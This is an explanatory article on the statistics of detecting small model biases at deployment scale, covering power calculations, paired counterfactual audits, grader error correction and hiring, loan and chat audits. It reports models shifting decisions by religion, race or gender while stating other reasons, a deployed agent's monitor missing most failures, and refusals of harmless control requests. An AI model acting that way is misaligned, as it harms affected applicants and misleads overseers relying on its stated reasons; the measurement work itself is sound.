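# Detecting Small Systematic Model Biases That Do Harm Only at Deployment Scale

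## How a bias too small to notice can do harm at scale

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies offer these models as chat assistants and build them into software that screens job applicants, reviews loan applications or drafts replies to patients. Before release, developers score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. After release, the same model answers millions of people, and any tendency in its answers is present in all of those uses.

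A model with a slight bias might recommend one of two equally good painkillers a little more often than the other, or turn down applicants from one region slightly more often than applicants with the same record from elsewhere. Someone who reads fifty answers won't notice the bias, and a test with a few hundred prompts will probably miss it too. Over ten million decisions, though, a bias of half a percentage point changes the outcome for tens of thousands of people.

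### Random error, systematic bias and unfairness

Most assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Some of those answers will be wrong, and at high volume it matters a great deal whether the errors lean in one direction. Suppose a model decides a million loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally likely, there will be about 25,000 of each. They nearly cancel, so the total number of approvals will typically be off by only a few hundred, though the 25,000 people wrongly refused still have a grievance. Now suppose that all 50,000 errors are refusals. With no wrong approvals to offset them, total approvals fall by 50,000.

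A systematic bias pushes a model's outputs in one direction on average, so it does not cancel out over many uses. Its effect also grows faster with use than the effect of random error. If a lender handles four times as many applications, the imbalance from random error roughly doubles, while the imbalance from the systematic bias quadruples.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) defines bias as a systematic shift in decisions that follows from the presence or absence of some attribute in the input. It treats unfairness as a separate question that depends on the task. A preference for Spanish speakers, for example, makes sense for a call center in Madrid but very little for a warehouse in Oslo, though the same statistical methods would detect it in both. The paper tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and found shifts that followed gender,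 race, Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. The shifts do not always go in the direction an auditor might expect. In the hiring task, every gender shift flagged favored women, and every racial shift flagged favored Black applicants.

### Rare failures and small shifts

Testing can miss a harmful tendency that rarely appears, or one that appears all the time in a form that looks normal.

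A rare failure is an output that occurs in a very small share of uses and that a reader can recognize as bad on sight, such as a recommendation to take a dangerous dose of a drug. If it happens in 1 of 100,000 conversations, then 500 million conversations will contain about 5,000 cases. These cases are hard to find, since a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of containing none.

A small shift slightly changes how often a model produces ordinary outputs. For example, a screening model might pass 50.0% of applicants from one group and 49.5% of equally qualified applicants from another. If 10 million people from the second group apply, 50,000 fewer pass than would at the first group's rate. No single rejection looks wrong, because the model rejects about half of all applicants. The bias causes roughly one in a hundred of the second group's rejections, but nobody can tell which ones.

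The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues illustrates how normal such outputs can look. The researchers prepared two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic applications, differing in the applicant's religious affiliation, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 decide on both. The model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a net gain of about 92 approvals. In one pair, the model rejected one version because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio but approved the other because good credit outweighed that ratio, although the finances were identical. Neither answer gave religion as a reason, and a reviewer who saw only one of the two files would have found the reasoning competent. Across all pairs where the decisions differed, only 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a reason.

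To find a rare failure, developers need a great many conversations or a way to provoke the failure, along with a reliable grader, meaning a model or classifier that labels whether outputs show the behavior. Reading more outputs does little to reveal a small shift unless someone also makes a comparison, for instance between two versions of one application or between users of the old model and users of the new one. After release, a person who receives dangerous advice, or a relative, may complain about a specific conversation, but an applicant disadvantaged by a half-point gap has no reason to suspect anything, so the developer receives no complaint.

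The two forms can overlap. If an update raises the rate of a rare failure from 1 to 1.2 in 100,000, each failure is easy to recognize, but the increase is itself a small shift, detectable only by comparing many outputs.

### Effect times volume

Both of the calculations above are the same multiplication:

expected total effect = per-instance effect × deployment volume

The per-instance effect is the average change, or harm, that the bias causes in one use of the model. Deployment volume is the number of uses over a stated period. Multiplying the two gives 0.005 × 10,000,000 = 50,000 lost passes for the screening model and 0.00001 × 500,000,000 = 5,000 bad conversations for the rare failure.

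The formula assumes that harms add. It gives the same total whether 50,000 people lose one opportunity each or 5,000 people lose ten, and it ignores that a human recruiter might later reverse some of the rejections. It also counts lost passes, which are not quite the same as damage. Any estimate has to start from the product, though there are serious objections to adding up small harms this way.

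OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts the February figure at more than 900 million. If each person's use stayed the same, that growth would increase the total effect of any bias by about a third within the year, without any change to the model.

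Prompt counts are older. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports that users sent more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, about 330 million of them from the United States. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the numbers. The daily total is almost certainly higher now, because ChatGPT has more users and, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use it more often as time goes on. Even at the mid-2025 rate, a failure in 1 of 100,000 prompts would occur 25,000 times a day.

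The volume used to estimate harm should include only the uses in which a bias can act. For a fault in medical advice, that is the number of health questions. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) states that health care accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide and that over 40 million people ask about it every day. If one in 100,000 of those people received a dangerous answer, that would be 400 people a day. The same document mentions billions of health messages a week, but 5% of the mid-2025 prompt count is under 900 million a week. Either use had grown a good deal by January 2026 or OpenAI also counts the assistant's replies as messages. Estimates of volume are often this uncertain, and the uncertainty carries over into the estimate of harm.

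How many people a bias affects also depends on how the assistant is used. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. Finished work reaches more people than an answer to a private question. When a recruiter has an assistant summarize résumés, a slight bias in the summaries affects applicants who never used the assistant.

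### What an ordinary test can detect

Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues used 1,336 inputs for hiring, 1,500 for university admissions and 2,500 for loans. At its mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT receives 2,500 prompts in less than a tenth of a second.

A test does not become less precise when a model gains users. The precision of a sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population behind it, which is why a poll of 1,000 people works about as well for a large country as for a city. But as a model's use grows, smaller biases begin to matter. At 10 million applications, a bias of half a percentage point affects 50,000 people, while the smallest gap the test can reliably detect stays the same.

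Suppose a developer gives the screening model 1,000 applications from each group, and the model passes 500 from the first and 495 from the second. A hypothesis test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the model treated both groups alike. Here the p-value is about 82%, so the result gives no reason to suspect a bias. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so they accept false alarms in about 5% of tests on unbiased models. In the loan experiment, the p-value was below one in a million, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

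The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a measured result from the true one. It is about 2.2 percentage points for the gap in pass rates between two groups of 1,000 applications, when both rates are near one half. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as many applications.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured result, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. In the example, the measured gap is 0.5 points and the interval runs from about −3.9 to +4.9. The data are therefore compatible with no bias or with a substantial bias for or against the second group. Developers who report "no significant difference" after such a test have not shown that there is no difference.

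Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. If the true gap is half a point, a test with 1,000 applications per group will give a significant result about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would for an unbiased model. About a quarter of those significant results would show the wrong group as disadvantaged, and all of them would greatly exaggerate the gap, because a measured difference must be at least 4.4 points to be significant in a test of this size.

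The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At that power and the usual 5% significance threshold, it is about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points in this example. Over 10 million applications, a gap that large would mean 630,000 fewer passes for the second group. A three-point gap would mean 300,000 fewer, and the test would miss it nearly three times out of four.

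Better designs can detect smaller shifts. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two versions of the same application rather than two separate groups of applicants, so differences between applicants did not add noise to their results. Even so, the smallest shift they flagged in the hiring task was 2.7 points, more than five times the half-point gap in the screening example. The same models may well have smaller shifts that were not flagged.

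Anyone who releases a model to a large public therefore needs to know whether a bias this small can be found, before release or at least afterwards, and how much of it is acceptable given the volume of use. A developer has to decide how large a bias would matter before choosing how large a test to run.

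## How many tests it takes to detect a small bias

Before running a test, a developer can calculate how many outputs are needed to detect a bias of a given size. Medical and survey researchers have used this calculation for decades. Miller (2024) explained how to use it for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and most later work on the subject builds on that paper.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions, so a score is an estimate with a margin of error. He recommends that developers report standard errors and adjust them when questions come in related groups. To reduce noise, developers should ask each question several times, or read the model's answer probabilities directly where they can. When comparing two models, they should analyze the differences question by question. They should also calculate a test's power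 before running it. Adoption has been uneven, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review of these methods.

### Comparing two groups

The screening model discussed earlier has true pass rates of p1 = 50.0% and p2 = 49.5%. If the developer tests n applications from each group, each measured rate varies by chance around its true value p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the gap between the measured rates is the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/n.

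To be significant at the 5% level, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all tests would fall short by chance. For 80% of tests to clear the threshold, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The test is therefore big enough when the true gap equals 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

n per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

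The first term is about 7.85. For the screening model, the second term is almost exactly 0.5 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so detecting the gap of half a percentage point takes about 157,000 applications per group. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a point takes about 3.9 million per group. *Statistical primer*, a guide to power calculations in medicine, uses a slightly different version of the formula, which changes the 157,000 figure by only a handful of applications. A developer who wants 90% power to detect the half-point gap replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and needs about 210,000 applications per group.

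Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared. The pass rate p also matters, because the number needed grows with p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. If a model gives some bad answer in 1.0% of cases and an update lowers this to 0.5%, about 4,700 cases per version are enough to detect the same half-point difference. Very rare events still require large tests, because the differences that matter are tiny. Detecting a rise in a failure from 1 to 1.2 in 100,000 takes about 43 million conversations with each version.

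### Comparing pairs

A developer needs far fewer tests if it gives the model two versions of each application that differ in one feature, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, because differences between applicants then add no noise. Only discordant pairs, in which the model passes one version and rejects the other, give evidence about the direction of a bias.

Score each pair +1 if the model passes only the first version, −1 if it passes only the second, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the bias, and its variance is approximately the discordant share divided by the number of pairs, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) sets out for paired comparisons of video models. The sample-size formula becomes

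number of pairs ≈ 7.85 × discordant share / bias²

If 5% of pairs are discordant, detecting a half-percentage-point bias takes about 15,700 pairs, or 31,400 decisions. Two separate groups would require ten times as many, 314,000. The bias would split the roughly 785 discordant pairs about 432 to 353, and the test has to distinguish that split from the result of 785 fair coin tosses.

| Bias | Applications per group, separate groups | Pairs, if 5% are discordant | Decisions changed in 10 million |
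|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 980 | 200,000 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 3,900 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 15,700 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 392,000 | 10,000 |

The gain depends on how consistently the model treats the two versions. If its two decisions were unrelated, half of all pairs would be discordant at a 50% pass rate, and the formula would again give 157,000. Two different models answering the same questions fall in between. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalyzed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula in fact assumes pairing.)

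In one of Kotawala's examples, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense with 10,042 questions. One version of the paired test gave a p-value of 4.9% and another gave 5.4%, so whether the gap counted as significant depended on the version. The figures imply that only one of the two models was right on between 5% and 6% of the questions. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

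Software makes it easy to get these calculations wrong. In another of Kotawala's examples, the correct answer is 1,028 questions, but a user who takes the output of any of three common calculators and applies the textbook adjustment for pairing gets 515.

Part of the discordance has nothing to do with the feature under test, since even two identical applications can get different decisions. Miller's formula separates this noise from the rest:

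n ≈ 7.85 × (variance between questions + answer noise / K) / gap²

Here K is the number of times the model answers each version of each question. Repeating answers shrinks only the noise term. In an example where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. If a bias test's discordance came entirely from random word choice, ten answers per version would give the same precision as one answer per version on ten times as many pairs. Repeats are therefore useful when prompts are scarce, but they don't reduce the number of model calls the test needs.

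In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point gap between two models takes 969 questions. The correct number is about 730, because the stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. Detecting a half-point gap takes 36 times as many questions, which is about 26,000 with the correct variance and 35,000 with Miller's.

Actual bias tests are much smaller. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness protocol for language models, increased its refusal tests from 30 pairs to 50 after a power analysis. Even with 50 pairs, it can detect a model that refuses one side three times as often as the other only if about 30 of them are discordant. Arcuschin and colleagues used 766 to 2,500 pairs in the final stage of their tests and found 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points. With 2,500 pairs, 5% of them discordant, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.25 points before correcting for testing many features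 at once.

### When a test finds no failures

If a developer runs 1,000 prompts and sees no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The rule of three gives a quick upper limit for it. If failures occur at rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. With 1,000 clean trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%.

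A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 1.5 million failures in 500 million conversations. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, the developer needs to test 300,000 prompts without a failure.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups. If 600 of 30,000 clean prompts are in Swahili, the limit for Swahili speakers is 0.5%, fifty times the overall limit of 0.01%. The same guide warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no serious events" should first ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

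The usual confidence interval is misleading when a test finds no failures. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large sample roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should not use such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They worry about the trend toward small, specialized tests, some with only 15 or 20 questions.

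To check the intervals, they simulated tests for which they knew the right answer. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate across the 80,000 datasets. With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. Two alternatives were reliable at every size: the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that gives sensible limits even near 0% and 100%, and a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming every rate is equally likely and updates that assumption with the data. After 1,000 clean trials, both put the upper limit just under 0.4%, slightly above the rule of three's limit because these intervals are two-sided.

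In further simulations, where the questions were related or two models answered the same questions, only a Bayesian model designed for that structure stayed accurate in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of examples, but note that the alternatives take almost no extra work.

Miller's formulas are safe for detecting a half-point shift in a common decision, because the test this requires is far larger than the sample sizes that raised concern. For rare failures, the formulas can be inaccurate even with a large sample, because their accuracy depends on the expected number of failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, about 37% of tests with 100,000 prompts would contain no failures. In each of those tests, the normal interval would have zero width and miss the true rate. The simulations seldom covered such cases, since few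 of their success rates were that close to 0 or 1.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent, but test sets often violate this. A developer might write 100 templates and fill each with different names and numbers, or ask several questions about one document. If the model has trouble with one variant of a template, it will probably have trouble with the rest, so the tenth variant adds much less information than a new template would.

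Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, such as the variants of one template. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 when cases in the same cluster are no more alike than cases from different clusters, and 1 when all cases within each cluster are identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information.

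*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model that has just given a run of "no" verdicts becomes more likely to reject the next item. Twelve models judged code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. On average, any history of earlier verdicts made a "no" about five percentage points more likely.

Temkit collected 84,088 responses and combined them into 8,387 observations, each comparing an item's verdicts with and without a history. The study had only 63 test items, so each item appeared in about 133 observations. Although the intraclass correlation for items was only 0.066, the design effect was 1 + 132 × 0.066, or about 9.7, so the 8,387 observations were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. At the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, the minimum detectable effect was about 3 points, compared with about 1 point if all 8,387 observations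 had been independent.

More calls per item would hardly have helped. As the number of observations per item grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of items divided by the intraclass correlation, which is 63/0.066, or about 950. Temkit had already reached more than 90% of that limit. The loss of effective sample size affected the study's conclusion about content moderation, where a test that ignored clustering gave a p-value below one in ten million, but the interval that allowed for clustering just included zero.

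Correlations between test questions can be much stronger. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect using school math problems made from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

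A developer can plan for this growth in spread. Qiu estimated the correlation from problems based on 15 other questions and used it to predict how much the spread would grow. The textbook formula gave a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5 because the comparison set had used up much of a limited pool of templates, which made its scores unusually stable. A version of the formula that accounts for the pool's size gave almost exactly the measured factor.

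Detecting the half-point bias requires an effective sample of 15,700 pairs. If pairs from the same template have an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the effective sample cannot exceed the number of templates divided by 0.05. Fewer than 785 templates are therefore not enough, however many variants the developer generates from each.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A computer can read a pass or a rejection directly, but judging whether a reply contains dangerous medical advice is harder, so developers use a grader, usually another language model. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags by mistake.

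Suppose 0.01% of outputs are failures, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. In a million outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. About 92% of the roughly 1,090 flags are false, and the flagged rate is about eleven times the true failure rate.

If the developer knows both error rates, the correction is simple. The flagged rate equals sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate), and solving for the true rate gives

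true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. In the example, it corrects a flagged rate of 0.109% to 0.01%.

However, the error rates are estimates from outputs that people have labeled. If the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.02%. If the developer believes it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the method often gives negative estimates, and that analysts often treat the error rates as exactly known.

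*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an HIV survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error is so large because the estimate of the test's false-alarm rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. Even with larger validation studies, the corrected estimate can be very uncertain when a condition is rare. In an early coronavirus survey in Santa Clara County, California, the false-alarm rate was probably between 0.2% and 1.2%. One reanalysis in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* estimated that between 0% and 2.1% of people had been infected.

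The same problem arises with language-model graders. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Since a grader can process a huge number of outputs cheaply, uncertainty from the test almost disappears, and precision depends only on the number of human labels. Measuring rare failures takes a great many labels. In the 0.01% example, people would have to label about 400,000 harmless outputs to estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.005 points, and the 95% interval for the corrected rate would still extend to about zero.

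Having people check the 1,090 flagged outputs takes much less work. They would confirm the 90 real failures and discard the rest, so the false-alarm rate would no longer matter. They would not find the ten failures the grader missed, and estimating the grader's miss rate requires a separate set of known failures.

When a grader flags nothing, the main danger is that it missed failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader that monitored a deployed transaction agent recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and it flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a zero from such a grader sets no limit on the true failure rate unless people label some outputs independently. If those labels showed that the grader catches 20% of failures, the rule of three would apply again, with an upper limit of 15/n instead of 3/n.

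If the grader has the same error rates on both versions of an input, it only shrinks the measured bias. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a half-point bias looks like 0.4 points, and the test has to be about 1.6 times as large as with a perfect grader. If the error rates differ between the versions, the grader can hide a real bias or make one appear where none exists. For example, a false-alarm rate half a point higher for replies in one dialect would look like a half-point bias in the model.

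Lee and colleagues show that their correction holds even when the test set and the labeled set contain different shares of good answers, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on two models answering biology questions. One grader could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones for the first model but did considerably better for the second. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, a corrected comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Edwards and colleagues therefore advise estimating error rates separately for each group, which at least doubles the labeling.

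A program that extracts yes/no verdicts from responses can itself be biased. Temkit's first one recognized "no" more readily than "yes", and replacing it with an unbiased version increased the measured effect by about a fifth. A further 7% of responses fit neither answer, and depending on how one counts them, the overall effect could be almost twice as large as reported or close to zero. The study's main finding also suggests that a model grading many outputs in one conversation may drift toward "no", so Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item.

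### Which obstacle binds

Sample size is the easiest of these problems to solve with money. Temkit, working alone, collected more than 84,000 responses. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per decision, the 314,000 decisions needed to detect a half-point gap between separate groups would cost about $300, and the 7.8 million needed for a tenth of a point would cost about $7,800. Using pairs would cut these costs to a tenth. A developer whose model serves hundreds of millions of people can afford either test, so most bias tests are small largely by choice.

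Making more calls does not correct for test prompts that differ from real use. Suppose the half-point bias comes entirely from short applications, where it is a full point, and short applications make up half of what the deployed model receives. If they make up only a tenth of the test set, the test measures a bias of 0.1 points, and a larger sample with the same mix only makes that incorrect estimate more precise. Qiu found this type of error in a test of coding systems, where choosing software projects with equal probability, and then tasks within each, lowered average scores by 3 to 4 points compared with the full set of tasks. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of the error, but only because the composition of the full set was known. Before release, developers know much less about what users will ask, although they can replay real conversations that users had with an earlier model.

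The supply of varied, realistic prompts limits how well tests can detect small shifts in decisions that a program can read. The grader's accuracy is a tighter limit when testing for rare failures, since 300,000 outputs graded clean are weak evidence if the grader misses most failures. In both cases, a developer with money left over should spend it on new prompts and human labels before rerunning the model on old prompts.

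## Testing a model for one suspected bias

A developer who suspects a particular bias, such as a screening model treating applicants differently by race, usually checks for it with a counterfactual audit. The developer gives the model pairs of requests that differ in one feature and checks whether the outputs differ on average. Economists tested employers this way long before language models existed, by sending out fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

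### How an audit works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Each prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and combined one of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings with a made-up candidate. They wrote two versions of each candidate with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They drew the names at random from established lists so that no single name could decide the result. Each of the 14 models judged 24,024 pairs, four per posting.

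The model had to say whether to offer a phone screen, answering only "yes" or "no". The researchers set the temperature (how randomly the model picks words) to zero, so word choice added little noise.

The last step is to count the discordant pairs and test the average difference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, passed only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in pass rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test compares such a split with fair coin tosses:

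χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts. The result is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Because four pairs share each posting, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings to get a confidence interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favored Black names over White names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias reversed between model generations, though a single 2023 model is weak evidence about the older generation.

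The confidence intervals imply a minimum detectable effect of about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on how many of a model's pairs were discordant. The minimum was below half a point for nine of the 14 models. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a point would have taken hundreds of thousands of pairs. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the models without a significant gap, but its interval allows for a preference of nearly half a point for Black names, which would amount to 48,000 decisions over 10 million applications.

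### From scores to hiring chances

Some screening models score applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, and a bias in the scores can look negligible. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés on a scale from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Each résumé got a random name and a random mix of realistic work experience, education and skills. The résumés were not paired, but there were enough of them that the groups were equally qualified on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

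The researchers estimated the effect of these differences on hiring by assuming that an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of the sample. Compared with similar white men, Black women's chances of being hired were then 1.7 percentage points higher, white women's were 1.4 points higher, and Black men's were 1.4 points lower, which would mean 14,000 fewer jobs per million Black male applicants. The effect on hiring is larger than one would expect from the scores because GPT-3.5 mostly gave multiples of five. An average drop of 0.3 points could mean that 6% of résumés lost five points each, and if about a quarter of those drops crossed the cutoff, the hiring rate would fall by 1.4 percentage points.

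An, Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and other models for the journal version, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. Their VoxDev summary, *AI in hiring*, reports the same overall pattern, in which leading models favor women and disadvantage Black men.

If the four groups in the 2024 study were equally large, each comparison between two groups used about 180,000 résumés and could detect a difference of about 0.6 percentage points in hiring chances. Gao and colleagues got similar precision from 48,048 decisions per model because they used pairs.

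The two audits found opposite gender biases. In one, GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores than men, but in Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed men 1.9 percentage points more often. The prompts and tasks differed, and perhaps the exact model version did too. A developer who has measured a bias in one task can't assume it will have the same size, or even direction, in another.

### Names in ordinary conversations

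Most chatbot answers are not decisions, so there is no "yes" or "no" to count. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025), extended the audit to ordinary requests by replaying them under different user names to see whether the answers changed. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had the name in about 15% of chats. When one public prompt asked for five simple projects for "ece", the user's name, Ashley or Anthony, partly determined whether ChatGPT took this to mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering.

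ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote the private prompts between late 2023 and early January 2024. GPT-4o helped sort about 11.4 million prompts, and 30% of them fell under 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. The researchers kept up to 20,000 prompts per task and a separate random sample of 100,000, for a total of 1.1 million distinct English prompts. They removed personal details and used only the first message of each chat, since a different first answer would have changed what the user wrote next.

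The study covered four OpenAI GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo, 4o and 4o mini) and two OpenAI reasoning models (o1-mini and o1-preview). The researchers drew names from a list of 30 for the gender comparison and a list of 320 for comparisons among Asian, Black, Hispanic and White names. For each prompt, they generated answers using two random names from each group.

GPT-4o also served as the grader. Given a request and two answers, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom. When the researchers included who had received which answer, it labeled nearly every difference a stereotype, so they left that information out. They also ran each comparison with the answers in both orders, in case the grader was biased toward the first one.

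Chance alone produces some stereotyped pairs. If ChatGPT chose between education and engineering projects by coin toss, it would choose education for the woman and engineering for the man in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. The difference averages zero when the name has no effect.

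Crowd workers then rated a sample of answers to public prompts to check the grader. For gender, the correlation between their average ratings and the grader's was 0.86 over 50 pairs of answers, and the two agreed on the direction of the difference 90% of the time. In comparisons with White names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names, so the results on race are less reliable.

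On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on story writing, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. Since ChatGPT had the user's name in only 15% of chats, a rate of 0.1% would affect about 150,000 chats in a billion.

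The team also compared four of the models with earlier versions from before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. Across 19 tasks, the finished models' rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower.

This study's overall rates came from 20,000 random chats, enough to detect an effect smaller than 0.1 percentage points. If the grader found a stereotype in 0.1% of pairs and a reversed one in 0.01%, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.07 percentage points, based on the formula for paired tests. Averaging several answers per prompt would lower it further.

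A sample of 100,000 chats was large enough to detect splits very close to 50/50. GPT-4o proposed features that might differ between groups, then judged the answer to the woman more "positive and encouraging" in 50.3% of pairs. But its ratings of such features matched human ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.48 for simplicity of language. A split this small may therefore reflect quirks of the grader that no user would notice.

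### Why opposite biases cancel in an average

A bias can also affect whom a model agrees to help. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, on requests about power. Some users wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, some wanted another party to lose power, and some wanted to take another party's power for themselves. There were 192 requests of each type, plus 192 control requests that models often refuse although nobody's power is at stake. The study varied the user's and the target's nationality, the language, and whether the user was a person or an AI agent. An automated grader identified refusals and agreed with the majority of human raters on 88% of 60 transcripts.

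The models refused 24% of requests to take power from someone but only 3% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense. Both American and Chinese models were less likely to refuse to weaken a target on the US side of the US–China divide than one on the Chinese side, though the refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Among the requests about power that got a different verdict when the user was an AI agent instead of a person, 71% to 76% changed toward refusal.

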